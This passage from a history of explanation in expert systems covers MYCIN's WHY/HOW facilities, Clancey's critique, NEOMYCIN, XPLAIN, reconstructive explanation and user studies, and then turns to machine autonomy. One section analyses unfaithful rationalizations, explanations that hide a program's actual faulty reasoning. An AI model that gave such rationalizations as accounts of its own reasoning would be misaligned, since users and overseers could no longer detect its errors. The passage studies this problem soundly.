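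MYCIN's WHY command explained a question the user had not yet answered, whereas SHRDLU answered "why" questions about actions it had finished. The HOW command could also report rules the program had yet to try. In another consultation, from *Explanation* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, the user asked how the program was determining which organisms to treat. The program replied that it was using RULE095, had already used RULE162, and would try RULE115 later.

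### Where the explanations could go wrong

These answers were faithful largely because MYCIN ran the same rules that it translated. *Explanation* puts accuracy ahead of every other aim, including ease of understanding, and mentions the temptation to "dress things up just a bit". An expert looking for a fault needed to see what MYCIN had really done, even if it was unimpressive.

MYCIN's explanation routines could not read the interpreter, the part of the program that chose and ran the rules. Programmers wrote their own knowledge of the interpreter into the routines, including separate code that imitated it to report what MYCIN would do next. Almost any change to the interpreter therefore required a matching change to the explanation routines. Canned text has the same weakness, but in MYCIN it affected only the account of how the program used its rules, not the wording of the rules themselves.

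MYCIN also asked some questions without needing the answers for any rule. Physicians had complained about the order of its questions. They were used to giving certain facts about a culture, a laboratory sample in which bacteria grow, as soon as someone mentioned it, so the programmers made MYCIN ask for those facts at once. If a physician typed WHY when MYCIN asked where in the body a culture came from, the program had no higher goal to print.

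Davis wrote a special answer for this case. The program printed that the site was one of two standard facts to find out about a culture. It added that the site might be useful later and was "very important" for identifying an organism. It chose between "very important", "significant" and "relevant" by counting the stored rules that used the site for that purpose. MYCIN had asked at that point because the site was a standard fact, as the answer said. The rest of the answer was true of the rules, but MYCIN had not counted them before deciding to ask.

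### How far one WHY should go

Some rules only state definitions. RULE140, for example, concludes that a gram-positive rod belongs to the category of gram-positive rods. A physician who asked WHY several times and got a rule like this each time would learn little. Davis therefore let the user choose how far up the tree a single WHY should go.

He measured the length of each step as −log CF, where CF is the rule's certainty factor. A definition has a certainty factor of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it adds no distance. Rules with less certain conclusions make longer steps. The program added up the steps from the current question to the top of the tree and scaled the total to 10. A number after WHY set how much of that distance the explanation covered, so WHY 4 covered about four-tenths of the way.

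In the example in *Explanation*, MYCIN asked whether a significant number of organisms had grown in a culture. The next three steps up the tree were these, with the distances worked out here in natural logarithms:

| Rule | What it helps to determine | Certainty factor | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULE054 | Whether the organism is causing significant disease | .9 | .105 |
| RULE021 | Where in the body the infection is | 1.0 | 0 |
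| RULE095 | Which organisms the drugs should cover | .9 | .105 |

The three steps add up to .21. *Explanation* puts this about two-fifths of the way to the top, which implies a total of about .53. WHY 4 therefore combined all three steps into one answer, that MYCIN was asking about the number of organisms in order to determine which ones to treat. If this was too brief, the user could type EXPLAIN to see every step, or EXPLAIN 2 for steps about half as long as those of WHY 4.

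In 1975, Davis and colleagues described an earlier version that used a scale of 9, so WHY 3 covered about a third of the distance. The exact scale mattered little, since users mainly needed a way to ask for more or less detail.

The formula was a weak measure of what a physician would find informative, as both accounts acknowledged. Certainty factors are not probabilities, so there was no theoretical reason to take their logarithms. The formula also ignored what the user already knew. A rule with a factor of .1 has a distance of 2.30, about 22 times that of a rule with .9, even if the physician has known it for years. A definition has a distance of zero, although a student may never have heard it. Still, this crude control was an improvement on MAX, which had none.

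### Stored rules and the current patient

WHY and HOW were meant to be used during a consultation, mainly to explain MYCIN's current questions. Shortliffe also wanted physicians to be able to ask questions in English after MYCIN had given its advice. Kenneth Colby, who was working on PARRY at Stanford, suggested searching for keywords instead of trying to understand whole sentences. This worked fairly well because medical terms have few meanings. Carli Scott then extended the program, which eventually used a dictionary of about 1,400 words and some 50 sentence patterns.

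MYCIN had to determine whether a question was about its rules in general or about the current patient. Scott and colleagues therefore required users to name the object in any question about the current case. "How do you decide that an organism might be Pseudomonas?" was a question about the stored rules, while "How do you know that ORGANISM-1 is E. coli?" was about what had happened in the consultation.

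To answer the general question, MYCIN used two lists that it kept for every property, one of the rules that used the property as a condition and one of the rules that drew conclusions about it. It took the rules that drew conclusions about identity and used their templates to pick out those that mentioned *Pseudomonas*. It could also summarize these rules automatically by reading them. It printed that most of them used the site of the culture, the gram stain and the shape of the organism, and that the last two tended to occur together. Such summaries came closer than anything in SHRDLU to the general description of a method that Winograd had wanted.

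For the question about ORGANISM-1, MYCIN used the history tree instead. It reported that the physician had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of .3 in answer to question 9. RULE021 had then raised the total certainty to .47, RULE084 to .55 and RULE003 to .74. MYCIN could not have given this account from its stored rules alone, because many other rules could also have led to *E. coli*.

MYCIN kept no record of earlier questions, so the user could not refer to an organism from one of them as "it". SHRDLU had handled such pronouns well. MYCIN also could not compare two organisms when asked whether they were the same. The user had to ask for the identity of each and compare the answers.

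### Why it had not asked or concluded something

A physician might also want to know why MYCIN had rejected a diagnosis. To explain why something had not happened, MYCIN first searched its stored rules for every way it could have happened, then looked in the history tree for what had prevented each one.

When asked why it had ruled out *Streptococcus* for ORGANISM-1, MYCIN found one rule, RULE033, that could have identified the organism as *Streptococcus*. The rule applied only to a coccus, which is a round bacterium. MYCIN had already determined that ORGANISM-1 was not a coccus, so it had never tried the rule. If the user asked why the organism was not a coccus, MYCIN replied that it was definitely a rod, which excluded every other shape.

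Explaining why MYCIN had not asked a question could take several steps. In one example, the user asked whether MYCIN had found out about the patient's blood count. It had not, because only RULE109 would have used the count, and that rule helped to determine whether the organism was a contaminant (one that had got into the sample by accident), which MYCIN had not needed to determine. When the user asked why not, MYCIN listed six rules that could have used the information. The user picked one, RULE159, and MYCIN printed that the rule had failed because it applied only when there was reason to suspect a particular kind of bacterium.

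Each answer was brief and led to the next question, so the user could stop at any point. To explain why it had not asked a question, MYCIN needed only its rules, a record of what it had tried, and the programmers' knowledge of what could stop a rule from running. The heating controller's trace alone was not enough for this kind of explanation. MYCIN did not have to record every question it had not asked, which would have been an endless list.

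If the user asked why MYCIN had not identified an organism as *E. coli* when it had, the program ignored the mistake and explained how it had reached that conclusion.

Records of failure also helped experts correct the rules. *Explanation* includes a session in which the expert rejected *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a diagnosis. TEIRESIAS displayed RULE184, which had supported the diagnosis because the organism's family was unknown. The expert typed HOW to ask about the unknown family and learned that two rules for finding it, RULE050 and RULE116, had failed. RULE050 matched the organism's stain, shape and need for oxygen, but it applied only to infections caught in a hospital, and this patient had caught the infection elsewhere.

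The expert decided that a rule was missing and started to add one. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, probably RULE037 judging by its conditions, and he also logged in as the expert. The session shows how the records could lead someone to a missing rule, but not how easily a physician would find a fault that nobody had planted.

### The drugs that MYCIN could not explain

For several years, these methods could not explain MYCIN's choice of drugs, a large part of its advice. MYCIN had to treat every likely organism, but most patients should have no more than two drugs because of side effects, cost and drug interactions. Choosing the best drug for each of four organisms could mean prescribing four. Rules were awkward for comparing so many combinations, so the programmers wrote most of this step as ordinary LISP code.

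That code had no IF-THEN rules for the templates to translate and no goals to put in the history tree. MYCIN could therefore explain in detail why it concluded that a patient had *E. coli*, but not why it chose one antibiotic over another. *Explanation* calls this the most serious example of behavior outside the explanation system.

Clancey's *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm* describes the revision of MYCIN's therapy algorithm, which he first published in 1977. The programmers had patched the old code to handle special cases until they could no longer predict the effects of a change. Its logic was too confused to explain simply, so they started again with a three-stage method.

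1. Rules ranked the drugs for each organism as first, second or third choices.
2. A short program proposed combinations in a fixed order. It tried a single first-choice drug, then two first-choice drugs, then a first choice with a second choice, and so on.
3. MYCIN tested each proposal. The drugs had to cover all the most likely organisms, belong to different classes, and be safe for this patient, given any allergies or pregnancy.

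MYCIN recommended the first combination that passed. Only part of this method used rules, but MYCIN recorded the reasons for or against a drug at each stage. It also kept a diagram of the stages a drug had to pass through. A program called CHRONICLER used the diagram to find the relevant records and print them in a sensible order.

In one case MYCIN prescribed chloramphenicol for *E. coli*. When asked why, it printed that this was a standard treatment for *E. coli* in meningitis, that the organism was sensitive to it, and that the patient had no condition that ruled it out. The drug was also part of the combination that covered all the organisms with the fewest drugs. When asked why it had not prescribed penicillin for another organism, MYCIN reported that it had dropped the drug at the point where it found that the organism was not definitely sensitive to it.

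MYCIN sometimes left out a drug it had found acceptable. It described ampicillin with gentamicin as a plausible choice for the *E. coli*, for example, but the best overall combination did not include it. The physician could then enter a complete alternative prescription, which MYCIN would test and compare with its own. In Clancey's example, the physician's prescription consisted of a first-choice and a third-choice drug, while MYCIN's consisted of a first-choice and a second-choice drug. MYCIN printed that the physician's prescription was not as good and gave this difference as the reason. SHRDLU could not give this kind of explanation.

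Clancey had to rewrite the part of MYCIN that chose drugs before users could ask about its choices. The new method still gave acceptable recommendations for a library of more than 100 meningitis patients. Users had to name the drug, the organism and the recommendation in their questions, but Clancey found that physicians tended to type "Why ampicillin?"

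## Why an accurate trace can be a poor explanation, 1977 to 1995

A physician could ask MYCIN about nearly every rule it had used, but the rules often needed a justification that the program could not give. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalled puzzling in 1975, soon after he joined the project, over a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. He understood every word but could not see why the rule was correct, and he wrote an essay asking why it was so hard to understand.

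The difficulty became practical when Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. MYCIN's explanations were accurate, but they left out the medical reasons for the rules and the plan behind the order in which MYCIN pursued its goals. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey described his surprise at how little the explanations could do for a student. The rules had looked like ready-made teaching material because MYCIN gave good advice and could display its reasoning.

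### Why children should not take tetracycline

The rule applied to patients under eight. Its medical basis is a chain of causes and effects:

- A child takes tetracycline.
- The drug settles in the child's growing bones.
- The child's permanent teeth turn black.
- Black teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
- The physician should therefore not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN's rule went straight from the child's age to rejecting tetracycline. The program never worked through the steps in between, so a more detailed trace would not have helped. If a physician asked why it had rejected the drug, the complete and accurate answer was that the patient was under eight.

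The missing steps matter most in unusual cases. Clancey imagined a child with a potentially fatal infection. A physician who knows that the rule protects children's teeth can decide to break it, but someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether an exception is reasonable.

Like MYCIN, physicians often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed when Clancey asked them to. Other times, they gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't repeating steps they had consciously taken. Clancey thought experts could skip these steps because they were the same for every patient, but students need them, if only to remember the rule.

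An explanation could also go on indefinitely. A student might ask how tetracycline settles in bone, and the answer soon leads to the chemistry of molecular bonds. Clancey noticed that most people are satisfied much earlier, when the explanation reaches something they already accept. For example, when told that tetracycline blackens teeth, they don't ask why black teeth are undesirable.

### One rule taken apart

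His example of a more complicated rule was RULE535, which concerns meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Slightly simplified, it has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. The only evidence is circumstantial.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is weak evidence that the cause is *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2).

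If a physician typed WHY when MYCIN asked about alcoholism, the program listed the rule's first four conditions as established and the fifth as still open. It treated them all alike, but the people who wrote the rule had included them for different purposes.

The order of the first and third conditions reflects a plan. MYCIN checked conditions in order, so it determined whether the patient had meningitis before asking what type it was. This is sensible because bacterial meningitis is a type of meningitis. But MYCIN had no record of that relationship, and Clancey and Letsinger pointed out in *NEOMYCIN* that it did not even record that *Diplococcus pneumoniae* was a bacterium. MYCIN therefore could not explain why it worked from the general to the specific.

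The second condition limits the rule to cases in which no organisms are visible in a laboratory culture. When organisms are visible, a companion rule still counts alcoholism as evidence but gives it less weight. Clancey and Letsinger found 40 such pairs of rules. Each pair applied the principle that circumstantial evidence still has some weight when there is laboratory evidence, but the principle did not appear in any of the rules.

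The condition about age stops MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. If the fourth and fifth conditions were swapped, the rule would reach the same conclusions, but MYCIN would ask whether a six-year-old is an alcoholic. Nothing in the rule shows that the order of these two conditions matters.

Only alcoholism is evidence about which bacterium is responsible, and the rule does not explain the connection. Alcoholics tend to breathe in their own secretions, which can carry organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs. The organisms can then travel through the blood to the membranes around the brain. Alcoholism also weakens the body's defenses.

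The order of the rules was a further problem. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1982) called completely arbitrary. In one consultation, MYCIN asked about surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in a hospital, two childhood illnesses, removal of the spleen, and burns. This sequence had no diagnostic plan behind it for a student to discover, and often one question came before another only because its rule had a lower number.

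Clancey divided the missing information into three kinds. Support knowledge is the reason a rule is correct, such as the path from mouth to lungs. Strategic knowledge is the plan for choosing what to investigate next. Structural knowledge covers the classifications the plan uses, such as the common and unusual causes of a disease.

To show how support knowledge could improve an explanation, he wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For RULE535, it printed that alcoholism "allows access of organisms from the throat and mouth to lungs" and makes the patient susceptible to infection. It left out the rule's condition about age because that condition was marked as serving only to screen out unnecessary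 questions.

Clancey argued against making MYCIN reason through the same steps, because physicians usually cannot confirm each step for a particular patient. They often infer how an organism entered the body from the diagnosis. A program that tried to establish every step would therefore diagnose less efficiently. The knowledge that makes a conclusion understandable can differ from the knowledge that is useful for reaching it.

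### NEOMYCIN's account of its strategy

Strategy was different, because a program must work in some order, and that order can be one that makes sense to people. In NEOMYCIN, Clancey and Letsinger reorganized MYCIN's knowledge so that the program could report its strategy. They put diseases into an explicit hierarchy, moved facts such as the link between age and alcoholism into separate rules, and wrote the diagnostic strategy as metarules, which are rules about what to do next.

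When two possible diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, such as how quickly it develops, one metarule makes the program ask a question that distinguishes between them. According to *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983), NEOMYCIN had 74 metarules, grouped into 30 tasks and written without reference to medicine. The program applied them to medical facts stored elsewhere.

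In a sample case, before checking whether a patient had leukemia, NEOMYCIN asked whether the patient's defenses against infection were weakened for any reason. A "no" would have ruled out leukemia and many other conditions at once. MYCIN could ask questions in a similar order if its rules happened to require it, but NEOMYCIN could also state the principle of asking a general question before a specific one.

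When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient called Mary had a fever, the physician typed WHY. The program replied that it was trying to decide whether she had an infection and that fever was strongly associated with infection. Ten questions later, it asked whether biopsies had ever found granulomas, small clumps of inflamed tissue. It explained that it was trying to decide whether she had tuberculosis, which granulomas would make more likely. Both questions came from the task of testing a hypothesis, but from different metarules. The program could give a specific answer each time because it recorded which metarule it had used and which disease it was considering.

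Physicians could also type ABSTRACT to get the general principle without Mary or her symptoms. Because programmers and physicians use different words, NEOMYCIN asked users at the start which kind of expert they were. A programmer would read that a symptom "triggers" a hypothesis, while a physician would read that the two were strongly associated.

These answers, like MYCIN's, were faithful because the program ran the rules it described. They also covered more of its workings. But the programmers had to spend many hours with the people who originally wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what each condition was for. As with MYCIN's choice of drugs, they had to change how the program worked before it could explain itself well.

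Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN still could not properly explain any step that a programmer had written in ordinary code instead of metarules. It also could not give the reasons for its metarules or their order. Its answers could be tedious. When a physician asked how it was deciding whether Mary had tuberculosis, four of the eight lines it printed were about giving thorough consideration to recent findings. Trials also showed that people needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy.

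### The Digitalis Advisor's translated code

At MIT, William Swartout was having similar difficulties with his program, the Digitalis Advisor, which did not use rules like MYCIN's. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and some patients are unusually sensitive to it. The program therefore checked for conditions that increase sensitivity, such as high calcium or low potassium in the blood, and reduced the dose if it found any.

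*A Digitalis Therapy Advisor with Explanations* (Swartout, 1977) describes a program that translated its own code and trace into English. Its explanations could not become inconsistent with the code, as canned text could, but they also reproduced everything the programmer had needed to write.

For example, the program asked whether a patient had myxedema, a severe form of underactive thyroid. If the user said yes, the program could accurately report that it had then added myxedema to one list, removed it from another, set the "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to a third list. But the three list changes were record-keeping, which Swartout thought would confuse a physician, and setting the factor only hinted that the program was going to reduce the dose.

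In the spring of 1979, Swartout asked medical students and more senior trainees to use the program and say aloud any questions they had, which he answered himself. Some questions were about the program's methods, which the translated code could explain. Others were about the meaning of its terms. One user did not know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but not changing. Other questions were about medical reasons, such as why the program proposed temporarily reducing a dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

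The program could not have given that answer. Its programmers had used such facts to write the code, but the code worked without them. Swartout compared this to baking a cake successfully from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder.

### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

His solution was XPLAIN, which rewrote much of the Digitalis Advisor and recorded how it did so. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes two bodies of knowledge that the system used. One, the domain model, contained facts about causes and effects. For example, high calcium, low potassium and digitalis can each increase automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. This can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

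The other body of knowledge consisted of domain principles, which were general methods. One of them, for anticipating a drug's harmful effects, had three parts:

- Goal: anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- Reason: some finding in the patient can cause a dangerous change that the drug can also cause.
- Method: if the patient has the finding, reduce the dose; otherwise, keep it the same.

The principle did not mention digitalis, calcium or potassium. XPLAIN searched the domain model for findings that fit the reason. In a simplified example, it found high calcium and low potassium, filled in the method for each, and produced two instructions for reducing the dose of digitalis.

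This left open what to do for a patient with both conditions. XPLAIN checked the domain model to make sure that neither condition caused the other, since reducing the dose for each would then mean reducing it twice for one underlying problem. It also checked that having both was worse than having one. It then arranged the two instructions so that the second worked on the result of the first. With invented factors of 0.75 for calcium and 0.8 for potassium, a patient with both conditions would receive 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the usual dose. XPLAIN chose multiplication because repeated subtraction could have produced a negative dose.

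XPLAIN kept breaking goals into smaller ones until it reached operations the computer could carry out directly. It saved the resulting tree, along with the principle and the medical facts behind each step. This tree recorded why an instruction was in the program, whereas SHRDLU's goal tree recorded why it had moved a block.

Both versions of the Digitalis Advisor asked for the patient's calcium level, and in both a physician could type "why?" The old version began MY TOP GOAL IS TO BEGIN THERAPY and then went down through its subgoals to the current one. These are the contents of the two answers:

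| | Old Digitalis Advisor | Version written by XPLAIN |
|---|---|---|
| What is the program doing? | Checking sensitivity due to calcium, as part of beginning therapy | Anticipating digitalis toxicity |
| Why does calcium matter? | No answer | High calcium also increases automaticity |
| What will it do with the information? | No answer | Reduce the dose if calcium is high, as with low potassium |

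The new answer mentioned potassium because the physician had just asked "why?" about potassium too. XPLAIN had explained automaticity and ventricular fibrillation in its earlier answer, so it shortened the new one and pointed out the similarity.

The answer came almost directly from the saved record. XPLAIN took the opening sentence from the higher goal, the medical reason from the facts that had matched the principle, and the final sentence from the completed method. Swartout attributed the improvement mainly to this record, because the part of the system that produced English was fairly simple. He could also mark a method's record-keeping steps as relevant only to programmers, and XPLAIN would then leave them out of explanations for physicians.

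XPLAIN's justifications were unusual in being faithful to how the program had been written. Like the old program, the finished one did not reason about automaticity while advising on a patient, but XPLAIN had used the fact about automaticity to write the instruction. If the domain model had lacked that fact, the program would not have asked about calcium for this reason. Clancey's explanations of the meningitis rules had no such connection to how people had written those rules.

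XPLAIN still could not always give a medical reason. When a physician typed "why?" again about a question on toxicity, the program printed only that the current task was a step in a larger one, much as the old version had done, because the principle for the larger task had no medical reason attached. Its developer also had to supply any numerical weights, so the program presumably could not have justified them. For the same reason, the heating controller could not explain its figure of ten minutes per degree.

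Swartout had at first planned to create the records himself, because he thought getting a computer to write an expert program would be much harder than writing one by hand. He changed his mind because a computer that knew enough to explain the program properly would already have most of what it needed to write it, though he admitted that this was a conjecture. XPLAIN also avoided several hard problems in automatic programming, such as recovering from a dead end.

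### Explanations for different users

XPLAIN could leave out steps meant for programmers, but physicians and students also differ in what they know. Wallis and Shortliffe complained that MYCIN's explanations took no account of who was asking or why. Their example was a rule for combining carbenicillin with another type of antibiotic against serious *Pseudomonas* infections. The rule left out the fact that the two drugs are more effective together. An expert would know this, but a novice might need it to understand the decision.

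In 1982 they described a prototype that stored causal rules, along with information about how complex and important each part of an explanation was. It used this information to choose what to tell a particular user.

Suppose a programmer rates the complexity of each step behind the tetracycline rule from 1 to 10, giving 2 to the blackened teeth, 5 to the drug settling in bone, and 9 to the chemistry involved. The program might show a beginning student only the first step, a physician the first two, and a pharmacologist all three. If it used complexity ratings alone, however, the program might omit the teeth for the pharmacologist as too elementary. A high rating for importance would keep them in, since they are the reason for the rule.

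This kind of selection leaves things out of an answer without making it false. The student does not learn about the chemistry, but a program that keeps the full chain can supply the rest on request. However, the selection is only as good as the ratings, and a single level of expertise describes a person crudely, since an experienced surgeon may know little about antibiotics.

### Building a separate explanation

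An explanation made by selecting steps still roughly follows the order of the program's reasoning. *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) argued that a good explanation may need to reorganize that reasoning substantially and add information the program did not use. It treated explanation as a complex problem in its own right, with one part of the system reaching a conclusion and another working out how to present a convincing case for it.

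Suppose MYCIN has suggested *Diplococcus* as the cause of a patient's meningitis. Its trace contains RULE535, the rules that failed, and the questions about surgery, crowding and burns. A reconstructive explainer could ignore most of this and produce an argument in medical order: the patient is an alcoholic, alcoholics tend to inhale organisms from the mouth, these can reach the brain through the lungs and blood, and *Diplococcus* is commonly found in the mouth. A physician might say something close to this to a colleague, although MYCIN did not reason that way.

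In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk applied the approach to plans for making parts on a lathe, a machine that shapes metal while spinning it. Their program built its explanations from a formal and an informal knowledge base, without relying on the planning program's trace of how it had produced the plan.

The argument for reconstruction is that most users want to know whether to accept a conclusion. Readers can check a published mathematical proof without knowing about the failed attempts it leaves out, and a physician can judge whether alcoholism makes *Diplococcus* more likely without knowing the number of the rule MYCIN used. Clancey's interviews suggest that human experts also assemble many of their justifications after reaching a conclusion.

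But a reconstructed explanation can hide a fault. Suppose a programmer has entered a rule incorrectly, so that MYCIN suggests *Diplococcus* for every patient with burns, and one of these patients is also an alcoholic. An explainer that receives only the conclusion and the patient's details could print the argument about alcoholism, which is medically sound and fits the patient. MYCIN's own trace would have shown the rule about burns, but the physician reading this explanation would have no reason to suspect it. Swartout wanted explanations to reveal when someone was using a program beyond its limits, and this kind of reconstruction would make that harder.

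Such an explanation is a rationalization, even if every statement in it about the world is true. Kühn and Birk's explanations may have been good arguments for using a plan, but they did not describe how the planning program had arrived at it. This distinction also matters for neural systems, whose explanations can be fluent even when they are unfaithful.

Clancey described a false explanation that was still useful. Medical students learned to think of "bacteria eating glucose" to remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord is a sign of bacterial meningitis, though biological research had discredited this account. That account would be a poor guide, however, for a physician deciding when the sign might be misleading.

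The choice therefore depends partly on what the user needs to do. A programmer looking for a fault needs the trace, even if it is hard to read. A student may learn more from an explanation built around causes, and a physician deciding on a treatment can use a sound argument from any source. But the physician is also the person best placed to notice when the program has gone wrong, and so may need the trace too. A system could provide both the trace and an argument, labeling one as what it did and the other as why its conclusion is reasonable. It would be useful to know if the two had little in common.

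Clancey originally thought of support knowledge as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 he was less confident about justifications, and wrote that people could produce any number of rationalizations for or against a rule as circumstances changed. He thought a justification should instead record past events, describing what had been wrong with the previous version of the rule and how people had been using it.

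### What users preferred

Most of the evidence for these designs came from sample dialogues that their builders had chosen. *An Analysis of Physician Attitudes Regarding Computer-Based Clinical Consultation Systems* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) was a partial exception. It reported the survey in which physicians rated fifteen possible demands and put explanation first. They put never making an incorrect diagnosis near the bottom, perhaps because they did not expect that of anyone.

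The physicians were rating a description, though, and "explain" could have meant any of the methods in this section. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) compared three of them. Twenty practicing auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system could provide a trace of its reasoning, a justification of the kind Swartout had wanted, or an account of its strategy, as in NEOMYCIN.

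For an invented example, suppose the system concludes that a company has not set aside enough money for customers who fail to pay:

- Trace: unpaid bills rose by 30% while sales stayed level, so a particular rule applied.
- Justification: when unpaid bills grow faster than sales, customers are taking longer to pay, and older debts are less likely to be paid at all.
- Strategy: the system checks the accounts with the largest unexplained changes first.

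Ye and Johnson measured how much the auditors' belief in the conclusions changed after they received explanations. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications had the greatest effect. This supports Clancey's and Swartout's view that a trace leaves out something users care about. But the experiment was small and covered only one profession, and Ye and Johnson expected the result to hold mainly in fields like auditing, where decisions have serious consequences and are hard to verify.

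The experiment was also about persuasion. A simulated system can present a justification that played no part in any reasoning, and the auditors' change of belief does not show whether they got better at telling good advice from bad. To test that, an experimenter would have to include some wrong conclusions, each with a plausible justification, and count how many the auditors accepted.

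## What the reports showed about machine autonomy, 1972 to 2004

Neither SHRDLU nor MYCIN had goal autonomy. When a user kept asking SHRDLU "why?", its reasons ended at the user's own command. MYCIN's reasons ended at the goal of choosing a treatment, which its designers had fixed before any physician used it. Every reason that either program could give led back to someone else's purpose, but that is weak evidence that they lacked goal autonomy.

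### Where the reasons end

Winograd chose the wording of SHRDLU's last answer, BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO. If he had chosen BECAUSE I FELT LIKE IT, the program would have seemed much more independent, though it would have stacked the same blocks in the same order. A program that often refused requests could also truthfully print BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO about the ones it carried out.

SHRDLU tried to carry out every command it understood and printed I CAN'T if it failed. It could never have truthfully printed I WON'T. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy asked when it might be legitimate to say that a machine could give someone the reservation to Boston it knows they want, but refuses to. If a clerk refused, it would be because some other aim or rule stood in the way, but SHRDLU had no aim besides carrying out commands.

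MYCIN depended less on its user than SHRDLU did, because a physician could not give it a new goal, but it depended just as completely on its designers.

People's reasons also come to an end. In 1751, the philosopher David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he has no answer, and Hume thought he didn't need one. Nor did the man choose to hate pain. Castelfranchi (2011) lists inborn goals as one possible origin of an agent's goals. So a program doesn't differ from a person merely because its reasons end, or because they end at something it did not choose.

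An employee who says "because my manager asked me to" can usually give further reasons, such as needing the pay or thinking the request is reasonable. These reasons affect what she does, so she might refuse if the pay stopped or the request became dangerous. She also has to rank aims that can conflict, such as keeping her job and getting home by six. SHRDLU had no further reasons or aims that could have changed its response to the user's command.

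A conscript who gives only "I was ordered to" as a reason sounds just like SHRDLU but may still be capable of disobeying. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out what each would do if the order were different or if obeying it had a drawback. With SHRDLU, anyone can find out by reading the code.

### Names that promise too much

Self-reports can also mislead because of the names programmers give to parts of their programs. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND has assumed what needs to be shown. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 understands. He thought the General Problem Solver would have caused less needless excitement if it had been called the "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher".

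His warning is especially relevant to programs that report on themselves, because their reports can include the programmer's names for variables. A user who reads "fear" on Aldous's printout cannot see the arithmetic behind it.

The best reply is to follow McDermott's advice and check which names are still justified. Suppose Winograd had labeled the reason in each of SHRDLU's event records G0034. For the event of cleaning off the red cube, G0034 would be the event of putting that cube on a green one. In general, G0034 would be the goal whose procedure set up the action, and without which the program would not have performed it. That is much of what people mean when they say what an action was for, so "reason" is a fair name in a limited sense. A fuller reason would also explain why the action was better than the alternatives.

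SHRDLU's liking for everything is much weaker evidence of autonomy. If LIKES were renamed G0035, a label with no meaning in English, all that would remain is a fact the program consulted when asked what it liked.

### Beyond the table of blocks

Another objection concerns the restricted domain. Many researchers in the early 1970s hoped to start with tiny worlds and gradually extend or combine them to cover ordinary life. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, most fully in the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, that this would not work. He thought a world of blocks was not a small piece of the everyday world, because even simple everyday activities draw on a general understanding of people and what matters to them.

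John Haugeland, another philosopher, illustrated the point in 1985 by imagining someone offering SHRDLU a squirt gun in trade for one of its blocks. Winograd could teach the program the word "steeple" because a steeple was made of cubes and a pyramid, which the program already knew about. To learn "trade", it would have needed the idea of property, which its world of blocks did not include.

The blocks in the program's world could not harm anyone, and no request ever conflicted with another person's rights or with the robot's safety. An accurate account of the program's reasons there therefore reveals very little about how it would act when it had grounds for refusing.

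Winograd came to share these doubts. In *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002), he recalled getting to know Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, who came to Stanford after three years in prison. Flores gave him a book on the philosophy of science, and their conversations led to a paper and eventually to *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), in which they rejected the assumption that human intelligence is basically the same kind of thing as a symbol-manipulating program. Winograd still believed that thinking was a purely physical process.

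Winograd (1991), in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, said that he had worked through SHRDLU's famous dialogue very carefully, line by line. The program had some chance of answering a question outside the dialogue if it was close enough in form and content to one in it. But he had never tried to make the program good enough to hand to someone who wanted to move blocks around, because the pressure was to produce a demonstration. He compared some of the field's work to Potemkin villages, which look good from the front but have too little behind them.

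This is good evidence that SHRDLU was less capable than readers of the dialogue assumed, but it does not make the program's reasons false. SHRDLU did clean off the cube in order to build the stack, even though the demonstration was rehearsed.

The general objection has held up less well. Today's language models can discuss trades, property and squirt guns, so computers are not confined to restricted domains. However, programmers did not achieve this by accumulating hand-written sets of facts, so Dreyfus was right about the method that most of his contemporaries had in mind. Winograd was half right in his 2000 interview with Vendelø. He expected statistical methods and more processing power to succeed at tasks once thought to need logical understanding, but he thought that machines with anything like human intelligence would have to come out of biology.

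### An argument in the margins

Winograd also doubted that computers could act on their own initiative, and he explained why in a Le Monde interview, *The Homo Sapiens and the Thinking Robot* (1983). McCarthy, who took the other side, added comments, often rude ones, to an English translation.

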